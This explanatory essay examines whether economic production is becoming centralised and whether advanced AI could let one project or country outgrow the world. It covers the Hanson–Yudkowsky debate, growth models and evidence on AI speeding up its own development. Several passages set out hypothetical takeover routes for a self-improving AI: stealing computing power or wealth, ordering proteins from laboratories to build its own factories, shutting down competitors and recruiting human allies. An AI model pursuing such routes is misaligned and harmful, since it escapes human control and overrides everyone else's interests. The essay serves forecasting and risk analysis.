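# Is economic production becoming more centralised or more distributed, and could advanced AI concentrate it in one place?

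## What centralised and distributed production mean, and why AI forecasters ask

Production of a good is centralised when a few places, firms or countries make most of it, and distributed when many do. Over the past few centuries the world economy has moved in both directions at once. Households and towns once made most of what they needed and now buy it from strangers, often on other continents, while a few large firms and a few countries have come to dominate many industries. AI forecasters study this history because some expect advanced AI to let a single project or country out-produce everyone else, while others think any project or country would depend too much on the rest of the world to get that far ahead.

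Economists call producing everything one uses autarky, and splitting production among specialists the division of labour. Tribes were largely self-sufficient until a few centuries ago, the economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999). Then people in towns took up narrow trades, and later whole towns and regions specialised and traded their goods across the world. In 1776 many families still produced their own crops, meat, clothing and even tools, according to CORE Econ's *Comparative advantage, specialization, and markets*, part of an economics textbook. The location of manufacturing also changed. The great manufacturing centres of 1600 were in Asia, but by 1900 Europe and the places Europeans had settled made most manufactured goods.

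### Ten villages, ten goods

Suppose there are ten villages, each with a hundred workers, and ten goods that everybody needs, such as bread, cloth, pots, salt and iron tools. At first no village trades. Each puts ten workers on each good and makes 100% of what it uses, so every good is made in ten places. Then the villages agree to specialise. One puts all hundred of its workers on pots, keeps a tenth of the pots and sends a tenth to each of the other nine villages. The others do the same, each with a different good. Each village now makes 10% of what it uses, and each good is made in one place.

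Whether production has become more centralised depends on what we measure. Suppose the things on a family's supper table once came from one village and now come from ten, while pots, once made in many villages, are now all made in one. Production has become more distributed if we count the villages that supply a family, but more centralised if we count the villages that make pots.

| Measure | Before | After |
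|---|---|---|
| Share of what a village uses that it makes itself | 100% | 10% |
| One village's share of all output | 10% | 10% |
| The pottery village's share of all pots, if its potters form one firm | 10% | 100% |
| Goods that a single village could withhold from everyone else | none | all ten |

A place's self-sufficiency is the share of what it uses that it makes itself. A common stand-in is trade openness, which is a country's exports plus its imports as a share of its output. Less self-sufficient countries tend to have higher trade openness. The pottery village exports 90% of its pots and imports goods of equal value, so its openness is 180%.

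A country's share of world output is measured by value added, which is the value of what producers make minus the cost of the inputs they buy from others. A weaver who buys thread for six coins and sells the cloth for ten has added four. If specialising makes all ten villages gain equally, their shares stay the same. If the pottery village doubled its output while the other nine stood still, its share would rise from 10% to about 18% (20 parts in 110). A country can gain a larger share of world output while becoming more dependent on other countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an analysis by Tom Davidson, gives the United States' share as roughly 25%.

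A firm's share of an industry depends on who owns the workshops, not where they are. The pottery village might hold a hundred rival potters, none with more than 1% of the trade. Or, before the villages specialised, one company might have owned the potteries in all ten, and so the whole industry, even though production was as spread out as possible.

Control of a single essential step is the hardest of the four to find in output statistics. Suppose the weavers all need one kind of needle, and only one smith knows how to make it. The smith may account for far less than 1% of output and still be able to stop the cloth supply. Computer chips are the standard modern example, because making them takes many essential steps in different countries. Forethought cites ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. If the United States were cut off from trade,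 Forethought argues, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could produce more chips. In the village example, every village controls a step of this kind, but a village that stopped trading would lose nine goods, while each of the others would lose only one.

### Why specialisation pays

The villages would do this only if it left them with more goods. CORE Econ gives three reasons why it would: people get better at what they do repeatedly, people and places differ in what they are good at, and making many units often costs less per unit than making a few.

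Adam Smith reported in *Of the Division of Labor* (1776), the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, that practice made workers much faster at making nails. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day, one who made them as a sideline could make eight hundred to a thousand, and boys who had never done any other work could each make more than 2,300. In a pin workshop that Smith visited, ten men divided about eighteen operations between them and could make 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He thought that an untrained man working alone could not have made twenty. He credited the gains from dividing labour to greater dexterity, the time saved by not switching tasks, and the machines that people tend to invent when they attend to one operation all day.

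The division of labour can bring work together in one building or spread it over several continents, and it was already doing both in Adam Smith's day. In his well-known example of pin-making, the work was done under one roof. His other well-known example, a labourer's woollen coat, took shepherds, wool-combers, dyers, spinners and weavers, as well as the sailors who fetched the dyes from distant countries and the miners and furnace-builders whose work went into the shepherd's shears.

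Two people with different abilities can both gain by specialising and trading, even if one is better at everything. In CORE Econ's example, a farmer called Greta can grow 1,250 apples or 50 tons of wheat in a year, and her neighbour Carlos can grow 1,000 apples or 20 tons of wheat. Greta gives up 25 apples for each ton of wheat she grows, while Carlos gives up 50. Economists say that Greta has a comparative advantage in wheat, because she gives up less to grow it, and that Carlos has one in apples for the same reason. When each works alone and divides the year between the two crops, they harvest a total of 800 apples and 44 tons of wheat. If Greta grows only wheat and Carlos grows only apples, they harvest 1,000 apples and 50 tons. Greta can then trade 15 tons of wheat for 600 apples, which leaves both of them with more of each food than before.

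David Ricardo applied the same logic to countries in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). In his example, a quantity of cloth takes 100 workers a year to make in England or 90 in Portugal, and a quantity of wine takes 120 in England or 80 in Portugal. If each country makes both for itself, the two need 390 workers in total. If England makes the cloth for both countries and Portugal makes the wine, they need 360. But if English capital and workers could move to Portugal and do as well there as the Portuguese, 340 workers could make everything in Portugal. Ricardo granted that this would benefit England's capitalists and the consumers of both countries. He thought it did not happen because owners feared for capital they could not watch over and people disliked leaving home. So comparative advantage keeps production spread out for as long as capital and skill have trouble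 moving to where they would be most productive.

The ten villages are identical, though. None has better clay or more skilled weavers, so comparative advantage gives them no reason to trade, but economies of scale do. A process has economies of scale when output rises by a larger proportion than inputs. CORE Econ's *Specialization, comparative advantage, and markets* gives the example of a firm that doubles its inputs and triples its output. At that rate, if a pottery with ten workers makes 100 pots, a pottery with twenty workers makes 300, which is 100 more than two potteries of ten would make. In a textbook model from Saylor Academy, the United States and France are assumed to be alike in every respect, and the world still produces more efficiently if one of them makes all the steel.

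An accident or a head start can decide which village makes the pots, since that arithmetic doesn't determine it. Afterwards, a newcomer who starts small faces higher costs than the established producer. The number of customers also limits how large a pottery can be. Smith argued that nobody can live by a single trade where the market is too small to take what they make, so a pottery of a hundred workers makes sense only if all ten villages buy from it.

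### Exponential and superexponential growth

Whether a lead in output stays the same or widens depends on the kind of growth. Under exponential growth, an economy expands by the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes the same time. Two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size, so an American economy eight times the size of the British one stays that way. Under superexponential growth, the percentage rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

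Davidson illustrates the second case with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. It describes a country whose growth rate is always proportional to its own size. Take two countries that neither trade nor copy from each other, one starting at size 2 and growing at 2% a year, the other at size 1 and growing at 1%:

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share of the total |
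|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 92% |

The larger economy takes 25 years to double the first time, 12.5 years the second time and about six the third. Under the formula, it becomes infinitely large in year 50, by which time the smaller economy has doubled once.

The usual equation for growth sets the rate of change of a quantity A equal to kAʳ. Growth is exponential if r is 1, but if r is above 1, A reaches infinity in finite time, a pattern *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls hyperbolic growth. Real economies do not become infinite, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), assumes that some limit missing from the model will take effect first. He also shows that superexponential growth need not reach infinity at any date. If the rate of change equals A log(A), the growth rate climbs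 without limit, yet A remains finite at every date. In both superexponential cases, a lead widens because the larger quantity always has the higher growth rate.

That result assumes that each country's growth depends on its own size. If the two countries in the table shared their technology and traded freely, so that growth depended on their combined size, both would speed up together and the larger would stay at 67%.

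Economic growth has accelerated in some periods and held steady in others. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas humanity's earliest doublings perhaps took millennia, according to David Roodman in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). But he also notes that American output per person has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Some forecasters think AI could bring the acceleration back. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines "explosive" growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, which would double it in under three years. In a later analysis for Forethought, he says this could happen because, once machines can do both mental and physical work, an economy can use its output to make more labour, which makes more output. He adds that most economists do not expect a significant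 acceleration.

### How the question reached AI forecasting

Hanson's 1999 essay criticised futurists for imagining technologies, including self-improving AI, that could do without the rest of the economy. He returned to the argument in 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In 2011 the two debated in person about an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI so effectively that progress keeps accelerating. The question, given in Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), was whether the first movers would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the term "decisive strategic advantage", which Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), summarises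 as a lead large enough for complete world domination. In 2025 Davidson asked whether a country could reach that position through economic growth alone.

The dispute has produced four views. Hanson holds that no single place can outgrow the rest of the world, because it depends on the rest for goods and ideas. Yudkowsky and Bostrom think a self-improving AI could do so alone. Davidson tentatively thinks a leading country or bloc could, if it worked hard to keep its technology from spreading. The fourth view is that factories and workers stay scattered across many countries while a few owners collect most of the income they produce.

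## The view that no single place can outgrow a world it depends on

Robin Hanson accepts that a small group could in principle supply itself with everything, but he doubts that doing so would be worthwhile. In *Dreams of Autarky*, he argues that futurists, himself included, expect far more self-sufficiency than people will choose, because they underrate what a group loses by doing without everyone else.

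### Where the bias comes from

A living cell makes most of what it needs, and a human body needs only air, water, food and a little warmth from outside. People gave up some of that independence when they began to divide work within a tribe, but a tribe of a few dozen people, the kind of group in which human minds evolved, could still supply itself.

The economy then changed much faster than minds could, as people and later whole towns specialised. A product in a shop may now come from far away, with parts from other distant places and materials from further still. Hanson grants that the transport looks extravagant, but people pay for it because the gains from specialising are vastly larger. One of those gains builds on itself, because specialists who work near one another are far better at improving what they do. A place that stops trading therefore loses future improvements as well as its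 imports.

Hanson thinks few people appreciate this, and cites their willingness to restrict trade between nations as evidence. Futurists make the same mistake, perhaps unconsciously, when they picture a future colony, factory or research group as something like a self-sufficient tribe. He adds that most literary utopias are set on islands or in isolated valleys.

None of this proves that the bias exists, and someone who had it could still be right about a particular technology. The view therefore depends on the economic argument, which Hanson makes case by case.

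### Colonies, factories and research groups

Hanson rejects the comparison that space enthusiasts have long made between colonising space and the European settlement of the Americas. Farming communities then were largely self-sufficient, the American environment was similar enough for European farming methods to work, and large numbers of people went only once the crossing cost about as much as a move within Europe. Sending material into orbit costs so much that a space colony could import only a tiny fraction of what it used, and few techniques from Earth would work there unchanged. A self-sufficient colony in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build, but there is little interest in one.

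Hanson's second case is nanotechnology, the control of matter atom by atom. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea, imagined factories the size of a refrigerator that could make any ordinary consumer product, and copies of themselves, from a few chemicals and a software design. Hanson notes that manufacturing accounted for about 15% of economic output when he wrote, and its physical capital, such as machines and buildings, for about 5%. Nanotechnology would directly cut the cost of only the physical capital. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap as well, a single device would need far better AI than anyone had at the time, because it would have to turn any design into a working production line, complete with quality control, waste management and recovery from errors.

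Hanson's third case is a "local singularity", which forecasters now usually call a local takeoff. A small country or a large company makes sudden advances that help it make further advances, until it is big enough to take over everything. He argues that this could happen only if the group's progress depended solely on advances it could keep producing by itself, and if progress in that one area were enough to overpower everybody else. He wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology. His counterexample is computer chips, which get harder to design with each smaller generation. The industry keeps designing them because a richer world can afford to spend more on the problem. On that reasoning, a chipmaker can't keep improving for long if its customers don't get richer.

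### What the growth record shows

Hanson doesn't expect growth to stay at its present rate. *Dreams of Autarky* gives three doubling times for the world economy, and each implies an annual growth rate:

| Period | Time for world output to double | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming | about 200,000 years | 0.0003% |
| From farming to industry | about 1,000 years | 0.07% |
| The past century or so | about 15 years | 4.7% |

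The last figure, 15 years, is too short a doubling time for the twentieth century as a whole. *Eureka all day long* (2025), an article on AI and growth, reports that world output grew by an average of 2.8% a year in that century, which doubles it every 25 years. Even the doubling between 2000 and 2019 took 19 years. The same article puts growth at 0.1% a year over the seventeen centuries before 1700, which is close to Hanson's middle row. Using 25 years instead of 15 makes the last jump smaller, but growth still became about forty times faster.

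Hanson extended the pattern in a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes and disputes. He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably go through another transition within the next few centuries. It would last roughly a decade, and afterwards output might double every few months or faster. In his figures, the doubling time fell by a factor of 200 at the first transition and 67 at the second. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about one month and just under three months, which is consistent with his forecast. Hanson and his opponents can therefore agree that growth may become extremely fast, but they disagree about whether one place would have most of it.

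He interprets the record as the growth of an integrated whole, in which advances in each part of the world depend on advances in all the others. His main historical evidence is that among regions isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly. Doubling times alone can't settle whether he is right, because they measure the world's total output, which can double just as fast whether growth is spread across every region or confined to one.

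He thinks growth is steady between transitions because a typical innovation is tiny compared with the world economy. American history fits this fairly well. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870, a period that includes electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and semiconductors. If none of those changed the long-run rate for the whole country, a single company's invention seems unlikely to. But growth might have slowed without a new invention on the scale of electricity every few decades, in which case some innovations are large and the steady average hides their effect.

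In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson also proposes a way for people to protect themselves if machines quickly took over most work. Workers would buy, in advance, a claim on a mix of stocks, bonds and property from around the world. The claim would turn into the assets themselves if a specified event happened. One possible trigger he suggests is the share of people in the labour force falling from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. The plan fits his view of how the gains would spread, because it protects workers only if widely held assets keep their value, and they might not if one project had taken over everything.

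### Many small insights

A team that kept improving its own tools might seem to be an exception, since it would need so little from outside. Hanson imagined such a company, called UberTool, in posts for his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. UberTool finds tools that are good for improving one another, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

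The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve one another, and he led a team that worked on the plan for years. At a demonstration in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate among a large community of people who build and use such tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software.

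One failed project is weak evidence. Engelbart's team also consisted of people, whose minds stayed the same as their tools improved. Yudkowsky's reply centres on this difference between the team and an AI that can improve itself.

Hanson gave broader evidence in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He discussed the "lumpiness" of progress, meaning how much of it comes from a few big advances. The few most-cited scientific papers account for a relatively small fraction of all citations, and this holds in every field, including mathematics. The speed and energy efficiency of the best locomotives also rose fairly smoothly from about 1800 onwards, with only occasional jumps. Hanson said that large insights do occur, but they usually need many small matching insights before they become useful, which smooths out progress.

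Hanson thinks intelligence has the same structure. If a brain were a program with 100,000 lines of code that spent 90% of its time on 100 of them, a researcher who understood those 100 lines could explain what the brain was doing most of the time and still lack nearly everything it needs for rare situations. He pointed out that computers had long since passed the estimated processing power of a cockroach, yet no machine could do everything a cockroach does. If intelligence depends on a mass of such detail, a small team can't leap ahead by finding one brilliant design.

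Hanson's book *The Age of Em* contains the most condensed version of this case, a list of fifteen arguments against a local intelligence explosion, each about a line long. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage. Hanson argued, among other things, that in sixty years of AI research the high-level design of a system had mattered only modestly to its performance, that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. He compared the scenario to a comic-book plot about a super-villain. A reader complained that the works cited in the passage made a much weaker case than its confident wording suggested. Muehlhauser, who considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the scenario, said he definitely agreed.

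Human beings look like a counterexample, because a modest change in a primate's brain led to a species that dominates the planet. Hanson replies that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design. In his account, humans crossed a threshold where they could watch one another closely enough to copy skills, and later explain them in words, so useful discoveries accumulated across generations. He takes this as evidence for the power of sharing, but it is also evidence that a modest improvement can have enormous effects once it crosses a threshold. Chimpanzees also got hardly any benefit from the discoveries humans shared with one another.

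Hanson told AI Impacts that the results of an experiment could change his mind. Researchers could vary the design of an AI system and the amount of work put into filling it with content, and measure how much each contributes to performance. A better design that improved performance by 10% would be useful but would make little difference to how the future goes. If it improved performance a hundredfold, one team could suddenly be a hundred times better than the rest.

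### How leads narrow

In the 2008 debate, Hanson listed the conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead tends to be larger when past wins make the next win easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller when firms buy inputs from one another, because the winner's suppliers then share its gains. Information leaks also shrink the lead by letting rivals copy the best design, and rivals can use leaked information more easily when competitors follow common standards.

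He saw a trend towards less unequal results from big transitions in history. The ancestors of all present life seem to have wiped out every trace of any other form of life on Earth. Farming and industry produced much less unequal results, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily and others could copy what worked. He expected this trend to continue. But two transitions are thin evidence for a trend, and leaks are partly a matter of choice, since a company that knows its lead depends on secrecy will spend money to protect it.

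When Hanson reposted extracts from *Dreams of Autarky* on Overcoming Bias during the debate, a commenter objected that firms like Google were a bigger worry than isolated groups. The commenter argued that such firms take from the rest of the world but keep some of what they build to themselves, so they improve with the help of tools that nobody outside can use. Their only cost, on this view, is the money they could have made by selling those tools.

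This is a serious gap in the essay. Hanson compared isolated groups with connected ones and concluded that the connected ones would stay far more capable. But the firm in the objection is connected, since it buys chips and electricity and reads published research like everyone else. It keeps only its own discoveries secret, and depending on the world's inputs doesn't oblige it to share them. To rule out a runaway lead for such a firm, Hanson has to rely on his other claims, which are that secrets leak, that suppliers take a large share of the gains, and that a private team misses too many of the small improvements an open community would find.

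In the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), Hanson still gave a very low prior probability to the sudden arrival of a self-improving superintelligence. He argued that firms are already superintelligences of a kind, and that they improve only slowly.

### The forecast about software

*Dreams of Autarky* ends with a prediction that events have since tested. Hanson suggested that software would improve gradually, and that the world's programs together would far surpass human intelligence "long before anyone bothers to make a single module" that could pass a Turing test by convincing someone talking to it remotely that it was human.

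The prediction rested on the relative costs of software and human workers. Small pieces of software were cheap to run and copy but expensive to adapt, because each one worked only in the setting its programmers had planned for. Human workers were expensive, but the broad common sense that everyone picks up made them adaptable. CYC, a project to write common sense into software, had not changed this. It was usually cheaper to use machines for heavy calculation and people for tasks that needed general knowledge. Hanson saw little reason for that to change soon unless someone managed to copy a human brain into a computer.

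Broad single systems arrived before specialised software became collectively much smarter than people. One large language model can pass for human in conversation, translate, write programs and answer questions about law or medicine. Earlier specialised software did beat people at arithmetic, chess and searching through documents. Hanson was wrong about the order, and also about the economics behind it, since companies found it worth paying to put a wide range of knowledge into one model and then adapt it to many jobs.

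This also weakens his later argument about detail. A language model does contain an enormous amount of detail, stored in billions of adjustable numbers, which fits his view that intelligence needs a great deal of specific content. But a fairly simple training procedure extracted that content from a vast collection of text, so no community of programmers had to write it piece by piece. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson doubted that any easy learning algorithm could find what evolution had found, and thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Progress since then has made that estimate look much too long.

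The way companies built these models fits the rest of the essay much better, because no developer of a language model has been anywhere near self-sufficient. Millions of people wrote the text the models were trained on. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design most language models use, and rivals were free to build on it. The chips came from a supply chain that runs through several countries and relies on machines from the Dutch firm ASML.

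Hanson used the word "autarky" for two kinds of independence. A program is independent if it works in many settings without anyone rewriting it, while a producer is independent if it needs nothing from other producers. Language models have the first kind of independence, but the companies that make them lack the second. Hanson's failed prediction about Turing tests concerned only the first kind, so it does not undermine his case against a local singularity, which depends on the second.

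This view does lose some support, because the technology missing in Hanson's argument against the self-sufficient factory was advanced AI. If AI can learn to handle quality control, waste and errors for any product, that obstacle disappears. That leaves Hanson's point in the essay that isolated groups will become more capable, but so will groups that trade. A factory that trades could run the same AI and still buy from everyone else.

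## The view that a self-improving AI could outgrow the rest of the world alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that countries stay close together economically because knowledge flows between them. He thinks a self-improving AI could be an exception, because its improvements might never leave the project that made them. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) bases this case on an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design an even better machine.

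### What an AI gains by improving itself

Yudkowsky's central question is how much an AI gains by using its thinking to improve its own thinking. He illustrates it with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1.

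In the Chicago reactor, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons, which come out almost immediately, had given the same k on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how soon each return arrives as well as on its size.

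Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

- **k below 1.** Each further improvement costs far more than the last. Suppose an AI that invests w units of work gains only the natural logarithm of w. A million units would then bring a gain of 13.8, and reinvesting that gain would add about 0.00001. Progress stalls almost at once.
- **k slightly above 1.** AIs speed up the growth of the world economy, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
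- **k far above 1, with quick returns.** One AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals more computing power. It needs no new chip factories for its first rounds of improvement, so nothing slow holds it back.

His main reason for taking the last possibility seriously is human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if every gain in intelligence were much harder than the one before. People then invented farming, science and computers, but they could not use these advances to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent.

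The fossil record is evidence about natural selection, though, and AI engineers may find different steps hard than evolution did. Yudkowsky accepts this, but he would be astonished if engineers who could build something as clever as *Homo erectus* then struggled to reach *Homo sapiens*, since most of the brain's structure would already be in place.

Yudkowsky's scenario also includes a way for the AI to stop depending on other people. The AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular factories. It needs the world economy only until it can make its own equipment. Building the molecular factories is the step with the least support. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, and no molecular factories have followed. But AlphaFold did only that task,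 while Yudkowsky imagined an AI that was also an exceptional engineer.

### Why the leading country doesn't pull away

Yudkowsky argues that even if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country with the most of it doesn't move further ahead every year, because discoveries soon spread to other countries. When he wrote, China's economy was growing faster than Australia's, at about 8% a year compared with about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced.

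As hominids (the human branch of the family) became more intelligent, chimpanzees fell further behind because hominid genes did not enter their gene pool. Better brains may also have made further improvements more advantageous, which would have sped up hominid evolution. Yudkowsky argues that hominids still would not have pulled far ahead if their improvements had kept spreading to other primates.

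This fits Hanson's own evidence that small isolated regions grew more slowly than large ones. The two disagree about whether competing AI projects are more like countries or more like species. Engineers change jobs, read one another's papers and study rival products, whereas chimpanzees had no similar way to copy hominid genes. But China took decades to catch up, and if an AI made most of its improvements in a few weeks, its rivals might not have time to copy it.

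### The conditions for a local or a global takeoff

Yudkowsky describes what the world would be like under an extremely local takeoff and under an extremely global one, in which many AIs improve together by trading with one another.

| | Extremely local | Extremely global | Direction by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange between AIs | Designs differ so much that projects can't cheaply share improvements | AIs are similar enough to trade knowledge, code and algorithms | Closer to global |
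| Secrecy | Leading projects keep most of their research to themselves | Selling an innovation pays far better than hoarding it | Local for methods, global for use of the models |
| Number of projects | Few leading projects | Very many projects | Local at the front |
| Source of improvement | One project's unshared algorithm starts the process | Most improvement comes from other AIs and published research | Between the two |
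| Unity | One AI can run on ever more hardware and keep coherent goals | A large AI has to split into parts with their own goals | Unsettled |
| Size of leads | A late jump in ability turns a lead of days into a gulf | Rivals are always close behind | Closer to global |
| Treatment of laggards | The leader can shut down or restrict its competitors | Laggards catch up cheaply, and leaders don't absorb or eliminate them | Closer to global |
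| Outcome | One body makes the decisions that matter for the whole world | There is much trade and no global coordination | Global so far |

AI designs have become much more alike since 2013, as Hanson predicted. Nearly all leading language models are variants of the transformer, so a technique that helps one often helps others. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In October 2024 a new training method called Muon cut the time by 21%, and the Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of it to train a much larger model, Kimi K2. Developers still can't move a piece of one trained model into a different one, but they can train a model on text that another model has written. This has become one of the easiest ways to share, although Yudkowsky treated learning from a dataset as what AIs would do if sharing were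 difficult.

The leading AI companies have become more secretive. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let outside researchers study how fast its models were improving, then removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. It wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the decision in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

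The same companies let anyone pay to use their models. A customer benefits from a discovery without learning how it works, a combination that neither of Yudkowsky's lists includes.

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, although many more build weaker ones or adapt models that others have released. No company is known to have started runaway self-improvement with a secret algorithm. Progress comes from private and published research, more computing power and, increasingly, AI assistance. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, but whether they act as one organisation depends on whether copies coordinate better than people do.

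One test on Yudkowsky's global list is whether leads stay small, so that nobody can solve 90% of the protein structure problem before somebody else can solve 88%. The history of protein structure prediction only partly fits. AlphaFold won an international contest in 2020 by a wide margin, but in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published its method, a University of Washington team published a rival system that was nearly as accurate. Leads between language models have usually been short too, and no AI company has used its models to shut down a competitor.

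These conditions may conflict, but Yudkowsky thinks large enough returns would make the outcome local almost regardless of the others. To illustrate this, he imagines a simple trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it, though he says that even he doesn't find so extreme a case plausible. The runner-up would be very unlikely to find the trick in the same five seconds, however open the field had been until then. The finder would also have no reason to sell it, since using it alone for five seconds would be worth more than any price.

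He leaned towards the local extreme mainly because he expected returns to be very large. He gave less weight to the incompatibility of AI designs, which he was already less sure of. Chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code openly, and this persuaded him that a global takeoff was "not completely unthinkable". Designs have converged since, so his case now depends even more on the size of the returns.

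A global takeoff could still leave most people behind. Yudkowsky notes that AIs might trade improvements freely with one another while humans gain nothing, because human brains can't install new algorithms. He compares these people to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment.

### How large a lead would have to be

A decisive strategic advantage, in Nick Bostrom's sense, requires a big enough gap between the best project and the rest. In his historical examples, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. How much a given lead matters depends on how fast everyone is improving. If ability doubles once a year, a project that is seven days ahead is about 1% more capable than its nearest rival. The same lead makes it 128 times as capable if ability doubles every day.

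The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a large enough gap would open, and wrote a dissenting note for Katja Grace's 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, and can earn more by selling the tool than by using it alone. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why.

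Bostrom's explanation is that AI could bring an abrupt jump in productivity. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to compete with everyone else. If we treat the budget as the team's original annual output, that jump would raise its output to $10 trillion a year. World output was then roughly $80 trillion, so the team would produce about an eighth as much as everyone else combined. A thousandfold jump would raise its output to $1 trillion, less than world military spending at the time.

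A commenter, diegocaleiro, replied that the requirement was too strict because a project doesn't need most of the world's output if it can control a small part that everything else depends on, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. The commenter added that an AI could steal wealth instead of producing it, and would eventually own most things if it stole faster than the economy grew.

Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold jump would leave the project with a modest fraction of the total, and that AI looked better suited to production than to war, which takes large investments in people and equipment. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant AI firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world without serious consequences. But he saw one way a small project could win. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity on Earth, a company with 0.01% of the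 world's resources might then hold 90% of them by value. He considered this unlikely, especially if others could see it coming.

The closest historical case in the discussion was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred soldiers defeated states with millions of people. Others objected that imported diseases had weakened the defenders and that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that an AI could find human allies too. The conquest supports the claim that a small force can take over a far larger society, but it isn't evidence that the force could have outproduced that society. The Spanish could also draw on the weapons and ships of a whole continent.

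Leading AI projects are now much larger than the one in Christiano's example. A project that starts with $50 billion needs to grow 200-fold to reach $10 trillion. Its revenue can also grow very quickly. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Four years at Anthropic's rate would be a 10,000-fold increase, though no firm could sustain that for long because the size of the world economy would limit its revenue. Customers pay for the models because they are worth more to them than the price, so they keep some of the gain, as Christiano expected.

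### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

The loop Yudkowsky described now partly exists. AI helps people build better AI, but it can't yet run the process alone.

METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for a 2026 assessment, the most detailed look inside one company. They interviewed about fifteen members of staff and examined test results for models the company had not released. An index combining scores from many standard tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*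 ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI).

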